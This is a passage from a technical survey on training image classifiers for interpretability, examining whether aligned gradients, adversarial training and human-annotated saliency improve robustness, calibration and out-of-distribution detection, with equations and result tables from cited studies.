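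This problem is more obvious in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, by Noack, Ahern and colleagues, because the targets are saliency maps from an adversarially trained network. Their loss decreases as the gradient of the correct logit aligns with the target, and it also penalises the gradient's length. They report better robustness than from penalising gradient size alone. Ganz and colleagues object that such methods depend on earlier adversarial training and so can't show that alignment produces robustness by itself. Noack and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't a practical defence.

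Noack and colleagues have one piece of evidence against pure distillation. Targets made with SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients over many noisy copies of a picture, worked better than plain gradients from the same robust network. They attribute the improvement to SmoothGrad maps being easier for people to read. But the average is also approximately the gradient of a smoother function, so this comparison can't separate the effect of readability from that of smoothness.

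### Aligning gradients with edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues avoided the need for a second network by computing the target from the picture itself. They had seen that the gradients of robust networks concentrate on the edges of objects, and asked whether this concentration was a cause of robustness or a by-product. Their target is

$$e(x) = |g_u * x|^2 + |g_v * x|^2$$

where $g_u * x$ and $g_v * x$ measure how fast brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel. The target is therefore large at edges and close to zero in flat regions such as clear sky. For each training picture, the trainer samples one class, favouring those the network considers likely, and uses the cosine loss to align the gradient of its logit with $e(x)$.

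On ImageNet, a Swin Transformer trained this way had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. This robust accuracy is 62% of what adversarial training achieves, and it is below the 51.58% from the gradient-norm penalty. The network was trained only on unmodified images, and the loss had no explicit penalty on the gradient's size. Distillation can't explain the result, because an edge map contains no information from another model.

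One of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' failed experiments counts against their general conclusion that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. They trained a network to align its saliency map, which uses the absolute value of the gradient, with the edges in the image. The maps came to resemble edges, but the network was not robust. Its gradient had the right size at each pixel, but the sign flipped rapidly from one pixel to the next. Taking the absolute value hid these flips, so to a user the saliency map would have looked much like that of a robust network.

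With the signed gradient, the network's gradients became smooth as well as edge-like, so the smoothness may have made the difference. Replacing the edge map with an equally smooth target unrelated to the picture, such as the edge map of a different photograph, could separate the two effects.

### A change to the gradients that leaves every prediction alone

There is also a logical gap between aligned logit gradients and robust predictions. Take any classifier with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and add the same function $h(x)$ to all of them. The softmax becomes

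$$\frac{e^{z_i + h}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + h}} = \frac{e^{h}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{h}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

The probabilities stay the same for every input, so every adversarial example still works. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla z_i$ to $\nabla z_i + \nabla h$, and $h$ can be any function. Suppose a logit's gradient has length 1 and is perpendicular to the target. If $\nabla h$ has length 10 and points along the target, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.995. A classifier with no robustness can therefore have logit gradients that look almost exactly like the desired image.

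This shows that aligned logit gradients don't guarantee robustness. It doesn't undermine the reported robust accuracies, because AutoAttack tests predictions. Some training losses are more vulnerable to this problem than others, depending on which gradient they use and how much their targets vary between classes.

| Loss | Gradient it uses | Effect of a shared function |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | The cross-entropy loss | None |
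| Noack and colleagues | The correct logit | Can satisfy both added terms |
| Edge regulariser | The logit of one sampled class | Can bring the cosine close to 1 |
| Ganz and colleagues, representatives | All logits | Can satisfy much of the loss |
| Ganz and colleagues, diffusion | All logits | Cannot fit all classes together |

The gradient-norm penalty is unaffected by $h$ because the cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities. The loss of Noack and colleagues is the most vulnerable, since it constrains only one logit for each training picture. $h$ can be chosen so that its gradient at every training picture cancels that logit's original gradient and adds a short copy of the target. The resulting gradient has exactly the direction and length needed for a low loss. The edge regulariser can sample different classes, but they all have the same target, so one large shared gradient works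 for all of them.

The targets of the form $r_c - x$ share the part $-x$. Suppose, for example, that a picture and ten class representatives have the same length and are perpendicular to each other. A shared gradient pointing from the picture towards the average representative then has a cosine of 0.74 with each of the ten targets. This might partly explain why these targets did so little for the transformer, although its penalty weight was also only half that of the ResNet-18.

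Diffusion targets offer more protection. They are gradients of log-probabilities, which satisfy

$$\sum_c p_c \nabla \log p_c = \sum_c \nabla p_c = \nabla 1 = 0$$

So if a shared gradient points towards some of the targets, it must point away from others, though it could still lower the loss a little. For a picture of a horse, nine of the ten targets involve making the picture less like a horse, and a shared gradient could fit those nine slightly better while fitting the tenth worse.

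The edge-trained network shows signs of exploiting the loophole, though a trained network need not do so. In the networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made robust by other means, the logit's saliency map and the loss gradient were about equally correlated with edges, at 0.56 and 0.57. In the edge-trained network, the correlation was 0.61 for the saliency map but 0.39 for the loss gradient. We would expect this gap if part of the edge-like gradient were common to all the logits, because the common part cancels in the loss. The researchers also tried to align the loss gradient itself, which would have closed the loophole, but training made no progress in 27 epochs.

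A straightforward fix is to align the gradient of $\log p_c$ instead of $z_c$, because any function added to all the logits cancels. This would suit the diffusion targets especially well, since they estimate that gradient. If a network trained this way were as robust as before, the case for alignment would be much stronger.

### Robust predictions and robust explanations

Saliency maps that look right don't necessarily make a network's predictions robust. Predictions can also lack robustness when the maps are stable, meaning that they stay the same when someone perturbs the image.

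Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, found a condition under which the two are linked. They used maps whose values for a class add up to that class's logit, up to a scaling factor. Let $I(x,c)$ be such a map, and suppose that an attack turns $x$, which the network assigns to class $y$, into $x'$, which it assigns to $y'$. Then

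$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1 + \|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big) \ge \tfrac12\big(z_y(x)-z_{y'}(x)\big)$$

To succeed, an attacker has to eliminate the lead of $z_y$ over $z_{y'}$. If the lead is 4, the changes in the two logits must add up to at least 4. The maps sum to the logits, so their total change must be at least as large. No attack can therefore succeed if training keeps the average change of the two maps below half the original lead for every permitted perturbation.

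Including both classes is essential because an attacker could otherwise leave $z_y$ and its map unchanged and raise $z_{y'}$ until it exceeds $z_y$. This is why earlier studies, which checked the map for only one class, found it easy to change a network's prediction without changing its explanation. A function added to every logit causes no trouble because it cancels in the lead, $z_y - z_{y'}$.

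Boopathy and colleagues turned the result into a defence that searches for the perturbation with the largest effect on the maps and trains the network to reduce that effect. They report that it beat adversarial training, particularly under large perturbations. However, the proof uses only the sum of each map, not which parts of the picture it highlights. Penalising changes in the logits directly would give a similar guarantee, so comparing the two methods would show whether the maps add anything. The defence also trains on perturbed pictures, so it closely resembles adversarial training.

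Recent experiments show more clearly that saliency maps can become more stable without predictions becoming more robust. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made the maps more stable when they added random noise to the image, but the maps changed more relative to the change in the logits. This measure of instability rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They then added a layer that blurs the network's internal activity. On Fashion-MNIST, this lowered the measure to 11.77, while accuracy under PGD was 66.8%, compared with 67.7% without the layer.

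People also preferred the blurred version. In one study, 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating out of 5 was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with the extra layer. The layer left PGD accuracy almost unchanged on both datasets in the study, so higher ratings for an explanation are not evidence of a more robust network.

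*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* reports that raising the learning rate can stabilise gradient-based maps. Its sensitivity score measures how far an attacker can change a map's direction, up to a maximum of about 2. For a ResNet-50 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a higher learning rate lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised clean accuracy from 77% to 83%. Adversarial training lowered the score only to 0.21. The study computes its maps from log-probabilities, so adding the same function to every logit can't affect them.

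This benefit often did not extend to maps of a transformer's attention, which show how much weight the network gives to each patch of the picture. The weights must add up to one, and a higher learning rate concentrates them on fewer patches, so an attacker can shift more of the weight elsewhere. The most stable gradient maps in the comparison came from replacing a trained network's activation functions with smoother ones. This reduced the ResNet-50's sensitivity score to 0.00, but it also reduced its accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing.

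## Calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs

Networks that resist attacks usually have readable gradients, but the evidence is mixed on whether their confidence is also more trustworthy. Adversarial training tends to make networks less confident, which improves calibration in networks that would otherwise be overconfident but worsens it in others. It also usually makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

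### Changing confidence without changing robustness

Robustness depends on how far an input is from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Temperature scaling changes calibration but not this distance.

Take a classifier with one input value $x$ and two logits, $z_1 = 5x$ and $z_2 = -5x$. It predicts class 1 when $x$ is positive, so its decision boundary is at zero. Dividing both logits by $T$ gives class 1 a probability of

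$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10x/T}}$$

For an input of class 1 at $x = 0.3$, the results are:

| $T$ | Gap between logits | Confidence | Slope of the gap | Size of the loss gradient | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | almost 100% | 100 | almost 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 95.3% | 10 | 0.47 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 73.1% | 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.3 |

At every temperature $T$, an attacker who can move $x$ by 0.4 succeeds and one who can move it by only 0.2 fails. But if the classifier classifies 73% of inputs like this one correctly, raising $T$ from 1 to 3 removes a calibration gap of 22 points.

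The gradients are also misleading about robustness here. A higher temperature always flattens the logits, but the loss gradient first grows and then shrinks. It is small when the network is either almost certain or almost undecided, but neither makes the network harder to attack.

The same separation appears in real networks. Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, tested label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than 100% confidence. On CIFAR-100, it cut calibration error from 8.0% to 2.5%, while error under FGSM only fell from 84.2% to 82.8%. (For language models, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) likewise reports that better calibration did not reduce vulnerability.)

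### Why studies of adversarial training seem to disagree

Chun and colleagues found that adversarial training worsened calibration. They trained a large CIFAR-100 classifier with label smoothing on equal numbers of clean pictures and FGSM examples, and its calibration error was 8.7%. The fairer baseline is the network trained with label smoothing alone, which had an error of 2.5%. Ordinary training, without label smoothing, gave 8.0%.

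Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared 71 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same architectures, and found that the robust ones were consistently less overconfident. By overconfidence they mean the average confidence on wrong predictions, which differs from calibration error. If $o$ is this average and $u$ is the average shortfall from 100% confidence on correct predictions, then

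$$\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} = o \cdot P(\text{wrong}) - u \cdot P(\text{right})$$

Suppose an ordinary network is 95% accurate, with an average confidence of 99% when right and 80% when wrong. Its overall average confidence is 98%, about 3 points too high. A robust network might be 85% accurate, with an average confidence of 75% when right and 45% when wrong. It is much less overconfident in the sense that Grabinski and colleagues use, but it is worse calibrated because its overall average confidence is 70.5%, which is 14.5 points too low. Grabinski and colleagues also suggest that adversarially trained networks are not better calibrated in general.

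The reported average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images is 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for robust ones, a large calibration advantage for the robust networks. But a network that is about 95% accurate and almost always confident has an ECE of only a few hundredths, so the 0.67 figure can't be ordinary ECE. The comparison is also confounded because some of the robust networks were trained on extra data and the ordinary ones were not.

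Their evidence is stronger on whether confidence can reveal mistakes. For one architecture, they measured how well confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions. On clean images, the AUROC was 89.6% for an ordinary network and 85.2% for a robust one. Under PGD attack, it was 9.4% for the ordinary network and 95.9% for the robust one. Because 9.4% is far below 50%, the ordinary network was usually more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

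Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on several kinds of pictures, which helps explain the disagreement. The appendix to their PixMix paper includes two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers:

| Measure | Ordinary training | L-infinity adversarial training | L2 adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, clean pictures | 5.6 | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| Calibration error, fifteen standard corruptions | 12.0 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
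| Calibration error, ten other corruptions | 20.7 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Calibration error, paintings, toys and other renditions | 19.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| OOD AUROC | 79.7 | 69.8 | 78.9 |

These are root-mean-square calibration errors. Adversarial training made calibration worse on clean pictures but better on all three kinds of altered pictures, probably because it lowers confidence relative to accuracy. Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident on altered pictures, so lower confidence helps there, but it can make networks underconfident on clean pictures. The errors have no sign, so they don't directly show which networks were underconfident.

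Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, used 2,000 held-out pictures to choose the best temperature for each network. A best temperature above 1 suggests that the network was overconfident, and one below 1 that it was underconfident.

| Dataset | Ordinary: best $T$ | Adversarial: best $T$ | Ordinary: ECE before scaling | Adversarial: ECE before scaling | Ordinary: test ECE after scaling | Adversarial: test ECE after scaling |
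|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.61 | 1.11 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.43 | 0.86 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SVHN | 1.01 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.17 | 1.01 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. The figures before scaling come from the held-out pictures.)

Adversarial training lowered the best temperature on all four datasets. This reduced calibration error on both CIFAR datasets, where the ordinary network was clearly overconfident, but increased it on SVHN, where the ordinary network needed almost no correction.

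After temperature scaling, the ordinary network had slightly lower error on every dataset. Networks trained against attacks of half the size did slightly better than ordinary ones on SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Temperature scaling is therefore a sensible first step for a developer who wants only better calibration.

The choice of networks may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), which studied 326 ImageNet classifiers, found that adversarially trained networks tended to have higher calibration error than their ordinary counterparts. Grabinski and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, but with only five robust networks, all ResNets.

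Researchers have also tried to correct the underconfidence during training. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) supplement ordinary adversarial training with examples that expose underconfidence, aiming to improve both robustness and calibration.

### Unfamiliar inputs after adversarial training

The evidence on detecting unfamiliar inputs is more consistent. Augustin and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered OOD AUROC from 94.2% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10, from 84.0% to 75.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 96.9% to 91.0% on SVHN. In the experiment by Chun and colleagues, detection error rose from 17.6% with label smoothing alone to 28.1%. The L2 classifier in the PixMix appendix lost less than a point, so the effect can also be small.

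These tests used the network's confidence as the detection score. If training lowers confidence on familiar pictures, more of them will score as low as unfamiliar ones. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, likewise note that adversarial training compresses the gaps between logits. They tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. Among networks less accurate than the standard ResNet-50, many adversarially trained, detection tended to get worse as accuracy fell.

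An attacker can also target the detector itself by slightly changing an unfamiliar picture to raise the network's confidence. Adversarial training gives only limited protection because it uses perturbed versions of familiar pictures. Augustin and colleagues therefore developed RATIO, which trains on perturbed versions of unfamiliar pictures as well:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon_{\text{in}}} L(x+\delta, y)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon_{\text{out}}} L\big(v+\delta, \tfrac{1}{K}\big)\Big]$$

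The left term is ordinary adversarial training. In the right term, $v$ is an out-of-distribution image and $1/K$ is the target, which gives every class equal probability. The method searches around $v$ for the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest from this target, then trains the network to output the target there. For CIFAR, the out-of-distribution images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web images.

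The researchers also tested each part separately. Outlier Exposure uses the outside pictures without perturbing them, and an earlier method called ACET perturbs only the outside pictures. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | OOD AUROC | OOD AUROC under attack | Average confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% | 62.0% |
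| Outlier Exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% | 31.9% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% | 39.1% |
| Adversarial, L2 limit 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| Adversarial, L2 limit 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% | 55.2% |
| RATIO, L2 limit 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% | 33.9% |

Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5. The attack on the detector could change each unfamiliar picture by an L2 distance of up to 1. Ordinary training and Outlier Exposure performed well without this attack but failed almost completely under it.

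RATIO also improved robustness on familiar pictures, from 65.0% to 70.5% at the same training limit. Part of this may be due to the extra pictures, since Augustin and colleagues suggest that seeing more images reduces overfitting. But the pictures alone are not enough, because Outlier Exposure used the same source and had no robust accuracy. ACET reached 52.3% without training on any perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures, so learning to ignore small changes to outside pictures seems to carry over to familiar ones. (ACET used a smaller network, so its results are not strictly comparable.)

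On CIFAR-100, RATIO detected unfamiliar inputs better on average than ordinary training, with an AUROC of 86.9% compared with 84.0%, but it did worse on pictures similar to the training data. Its AUROC was higher for uniform noise (99.6% compared with 73.2%) and lower for CIFAR-10 pictures (73.2% compared with 81.1%). As with PixMix, much of the average improvement came from inputs that look nothing like the training data.

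RATIO networks were also badly calibrated before temperature scaling, which reduced their calibration error on held-out CIFAR-10 images from 26.1% to 4.6%. Half of the training images came from outside the dataset, so the networks had learned to be underconfident when tested on CIFAR-10 images alone.

Whether this counts as poor calibration depends on how many unfamiliar inputs the network will encounter. Augustin and colleagues also measured calibration error, without temperature scaling, on a mixture in which half the pictures were unfamiliar and had random labels. RATIO's error fell from 20.0% on familiar pictures to 6.6% on the mixture, while an adversarially trained network's error rose from 1.1% to 24.2%. A developer who expects many unfamiliar inputs should therefore include them when measuring calibration.

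### Confidence and visual explanations

Augustin and colleagues also examined visual counterfactuals, which show how a picture would have to change for the network to choose another class. Starting from picture $x$, they searched within an L2 budget for the picture with the highest probability of target class $t$:

$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon} p_t(z)$$

This is the same kind of large targeted attack that reveals perceptually aligned gradients. As before, it produced only noise on an ordinary network, but on adversarially trained networks and those trained with RATIO it produced features such as pointed ears for cats and antlers for deer.

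Adversarial training and RATIO gave similar explanations for familiar CIFAR-10 pictures, but they differed more clearly when the starting pictures were unfamiliar. Adversarially trained networks then often became confident before any strong class features had appeared, whereas RATIO's confidence generally rose only after the features were visible. Users could therefore look at the picture and see more of the reason for RATIO's confidence.

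Explanations can also differ between networks that are about equally robust. On SVHN, networks trained with RATIO and with adversarial training at the same limit had robust accuracies of 64.8% and 63.0%, but the adversarially trained network's explanations had many more visual artefacts. This suggests that training on perturbed outside pictures improves explanations beyond what robustness on familiar pictures provides. However, the researchers compared the explanations only by eye.

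RATIO's loss includes no interpretability signal. The better explanations result from training for robustness and for low confidence on images from outside the training distribution, so they don't show that training on explanations would improve either property.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs with gradients

Gradients can also be useful after training, in post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from a finished network without changing it.

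*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced a detector called ODIN that combines a high temperature with a small change to the input. Temperature can affect AUROC only when there are three or more classes, because with two classes it never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence.

Suppose a dog picture gets logits of 5 for dog, 4 for cat and 0 for truck, while an unfamiliar picture gets 3, 1 and 1. At a temperature of $T = 1$, the confidences are 73% and 79%, so the unfamiliar picture looks more familiar. At $T = 1000$, they are 33.40% and 33.38%, so the order reverses. At high temperatures, the picture whose top logit has the larger average lead over the others gets the higher confidence. That lead is 3 for the dog picture and 2 for the unfamiliar one. Liang and colleagues observed this pattern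 in real networks, where a familiar dog picture often also gets a high score for cat but a low score for truck.

ODIN then changes the input to increase the confidence $S$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

This step reverses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by changing each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the network's confidence $S$. To first order, $\log S$ rises by $\epsilon \|\nabla_x \log S\|_1$, so confidence increases more for pictures with larger gradients. Liang and colleagues found that familiar pictures tended to have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones, so the step separates the two groups further.

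ODIN relies on large gradients for familiar images, but a gradient penalty trains the network to make those gradients small. The penalty might therefore make ODIN less effective, unless it shrinks the gradients for unfamiliar images even more.

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network, using cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar pictures that were accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. They had tuned it on 1,000 pictures from the same unfamiliar dataset, but they report that the choice of tuning pictures made little difference. ODIN helped much less when the unfamiliar pictures resembled the training data. For a network trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, 81.1% of pictures from the other 20 classes were still accepted with ODIN, compared with 84.1% without it.

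According to *DAVIS* (2026), GradNorm measures how far a prediction is from giving every class the same probability. It then takes the gradient of this measure with respect to selected weights, usually those of the last layer, and adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Familiar inputs should give larger totals.

For the last layer, the calculation has a simple form. Let $h_i$ be the features that enter this layer. The derivative for the weight connecting feature $i$ to class $k$ is $(p_k - 1/K)h_i$, so

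$$S_{\text{GradNorm}} = \Big(\sum_k |p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}|\Big)\Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)$$

The GradNorm score is therefore a measure of confidence multiplied by the total size of the features, and a developer can compute it without backpropagation. This fits the finding in *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) that the success of gradient-based detectors may depend on the size of the features rather than on the gradient itself. GradNorm also gives little information about which parts of a picture mattered, so its success is weak evidence that explanations help detection.

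Other detectors use explanations more directly. *GradPCA* (2025) describes GAIA, which looks for irregular patterns in attribution maps. These maps assign credit for a prediction to parts of the input.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) uses counterfactual explanations to measure how far an input is from the decision boundaries. For large networks, the method searches for counterfactuals in the network's internal features instead of in the image, which takes less computation. The paper reports an average AUROC of 93.5% on CIFAR-10, 97.1% on CIFAR-100 and 92.6% on a 200-class version of ImageNet. In principle, temperature scaling doesn't affect this distance because it doesn't move the boundaries.

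The counterfactual can also show a user why the detector flagged an input. But earlier detectors already used distances to decision boundaries successfully, so the high scores don't prove that the explanation itself improves detection. Researchers could test this by comparing the method with a direct estimate of the same distance.

### Current benchmarks of these detectors

Recent benchmarks give no reason to prefer gradient-based scores in general. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors, including ODIN and GradNorm, and found that none was best for every kind of training. Many worked well on standard networks but did worse when the training method changed. Detectors that used richer internal features were generally more stable.

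Krumpl and colleagues also found that detection of unfamiliar inputs improved with network accuracy only up to the standard ResNet-50's 76.2%, then declined slightly, contrary to the common assumption that more accurate networks detect such inputs better. The correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it, so the decline was weak on average, although some detectors lost much more than others. The researchers attribute the decline partly to strong regularisation, which makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more in the network's outputs.

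Unfamiliar pictures that resemble the training classes remain difficult to detect. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that post-hoc scores often stop improving on such pictures and depend heavily on the features the network has learned. This fits Li and colleagues' experiment with dogs and cats, and suggests that training may matter more here than the choice of detector.

### Measuring calibration after training on explanations

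PixMix directly measured calibration after training on images produced by an interpretability method, though most of its gain came from blending. The experiments described earlier on gradient penalties and alignment losses mainly measured clean and robust accuracy, which are weak evidence about calibration.

We also can't determine from the form of these losses whether they improve calibration. Dividing every logit by a constant changes the network's confidence but leaves the cosine loss of Ganz and colleagues unchanged, so that loss can affect calibration only indirectly. A penalty on the loss gradient depends on the scale of the logits, but in the two-class example, both very high and very low confidence can make that gradient small. The penalty could therefore push the network toward overconfidence or underconfidence, although the cross-entropy term discourages low confidence in correct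 answers.

Researchers could test whether a meaningful gradient target improves calibration by training some networks with one and others with an equally smooth but uninformative target, then measuring calibration on clean and corrupted images before and after temperature scaling. If the meaningful target gave better calibration only before scaling, adjusting a single constant, the temperature, could provide the same benefit.

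## Training explanations to match human annotations

An annotator can mark the part of an image that justifies its label, and developers can then penalise the network during training when its explanation highlights other parts. The markings give the network information that a plain gradient penalty does not. Networks trained this way often do better when the test data differ from the training data, but on the best-known benchmark, random markings worked as well as human ones. Later studies found cases where the human markings do matter.

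### Right for the right reasons

Work by Ross and colleagues started this line of research in 2017. For each training input, a person supplies a mask $m$ that is 1 for input values that should not affect the answer and 0 elsewhere. The trainer then minimises

$$L + \lambda \sum_i \Big( m_i \,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_{k} \log p_k \Big)^2$$

The added term shrinks the input gradient only where the mask is 1, which marks an input as irrelevant. A mask of all ones gives an ordinary gradient penalty. Ross chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant places instead of enlarging them in relevant ones because nobody knows how large a relevant gradient should be, and it should be small far from a decision boundary.

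The main demonstration used Decoy MNIST, in which every digit has a small grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the mask covered the patches, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on MNIST without patches.

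This is a favourable case, since the person who drew the masks knew exactly where the shortcut was. But that knowledge was not essential. Ross also trained a network without masks, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest as irrelevant, and trained a new network with those masks. One round of this restored the accuracy on Decoy MNIST, although someone still has to decide which of the resulting networks to trust.

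The penalty's weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. Developers normally pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this favours a network that uses it. Ross recommends raising $\lambda$ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy.

### HINT, SCR and CYBORG

Visual question answering became the main task for testing such methods. The network receives a picture and a question, such as "What colour are the bananas?", and can often guess "yellow" without using the picture. The VQA-CP benchmark detects such guessing by giving the training and test sets different answer frequencies. For questions that begin "What sport", the most common answer might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in testing.

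Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used maps of human attention to make networks look at the picture. The maps came from an experiment in which people saw a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. They covered about 6% of the dataset. The network sees the picture as a set of regions proposed by an object detector, and the importance $\alpha_r$ of region $r$ is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features. HINT then minimises

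$$\lambda L + \sum_{(r',\,r)} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r|$$

where the sum covers every pair of regions that the network and the person rank in opposite orders. On VQA-CP, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7%.

The network also has attention weights, which set how much each region contributes to the picture summary used to answer the question. Accuracy stayed at 39.4% when these weights were trained to match the human maps. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later layers need not use the regions the weights select. They hid regions one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and 0.10 with the attention weights.

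Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), by Wu and Mooney, only requires the regions to be divided into important and unimportant ones. It penalises the network when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. It also penalises the network when the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

CYBORG applies the same idea to image classifiers through class activation maps. The last convolutional layer of a classifier produces feature maps $f_n$, which show where in the picture each feature is active. The class activation map adds them up using the final layer's weights for class $c$:

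$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_n w_n^{(c)} f_n(u,v)$$

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, penalise the difference between the model's saliency map and a human one, after rescaling both to between 0 and 1. For pictures of faces and irises, non-experts marked the areas that supported their decisions. For chest X-rays, the human maps came from tracking radiologists' eyes as they wrote their reports.

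All these methods assume that attending to the right region makes a network generalise better. For this to work, the explanation must describe what the network actually does, a condition that Ross states explicitly, and the shortcut must lie outside the region that people mark.

### Random cues on VQA-CP

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested the premise by giving HINT and SCR the wrong cues. They inverted the human importance scores, so that the network learned to rely on irrelevant regions, or replaced them with random numbers. In one version the random numbers stayed fixed, and in another they changed every epoch, so there was nothing consistent to learn. The results are averages over five runs:

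| Training | Accuracy on VQA-CPv2 training set | Accuracy on VQA-CPv2 test set | Test accuracy, yes/no questions | Accuracy on VQAv2, same answer frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random cues | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 59.4 |
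| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 61.4 |
| SCR, changing random cues | 69.6 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 61.5 |
| Penalty without cues | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 62.6 |

For each method, the four kinds of cue gave test accuracies within 0.2 points of each other. Shrestha and colleagues drew 5,000 subsets of the test questions and compared the versions with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. All versions differed significantly from the baseline (p-values rounded to zero), but versions with different cues did not differ significantly from each other (p-values of at least 0.3). Networks trained with human cues and networks trained with wrong cues were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

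The last row of the table comes from a penalty that knows nothing about the picture:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p, a) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which evaluates each possible answer separately. Here, $p$ holds the network's scores and $a$ holds the correct scores. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including the right answer's. Shrestha and colleagues applied it to a fixed 1% of the training data and reached 48.9%, better than HINT with human cues.

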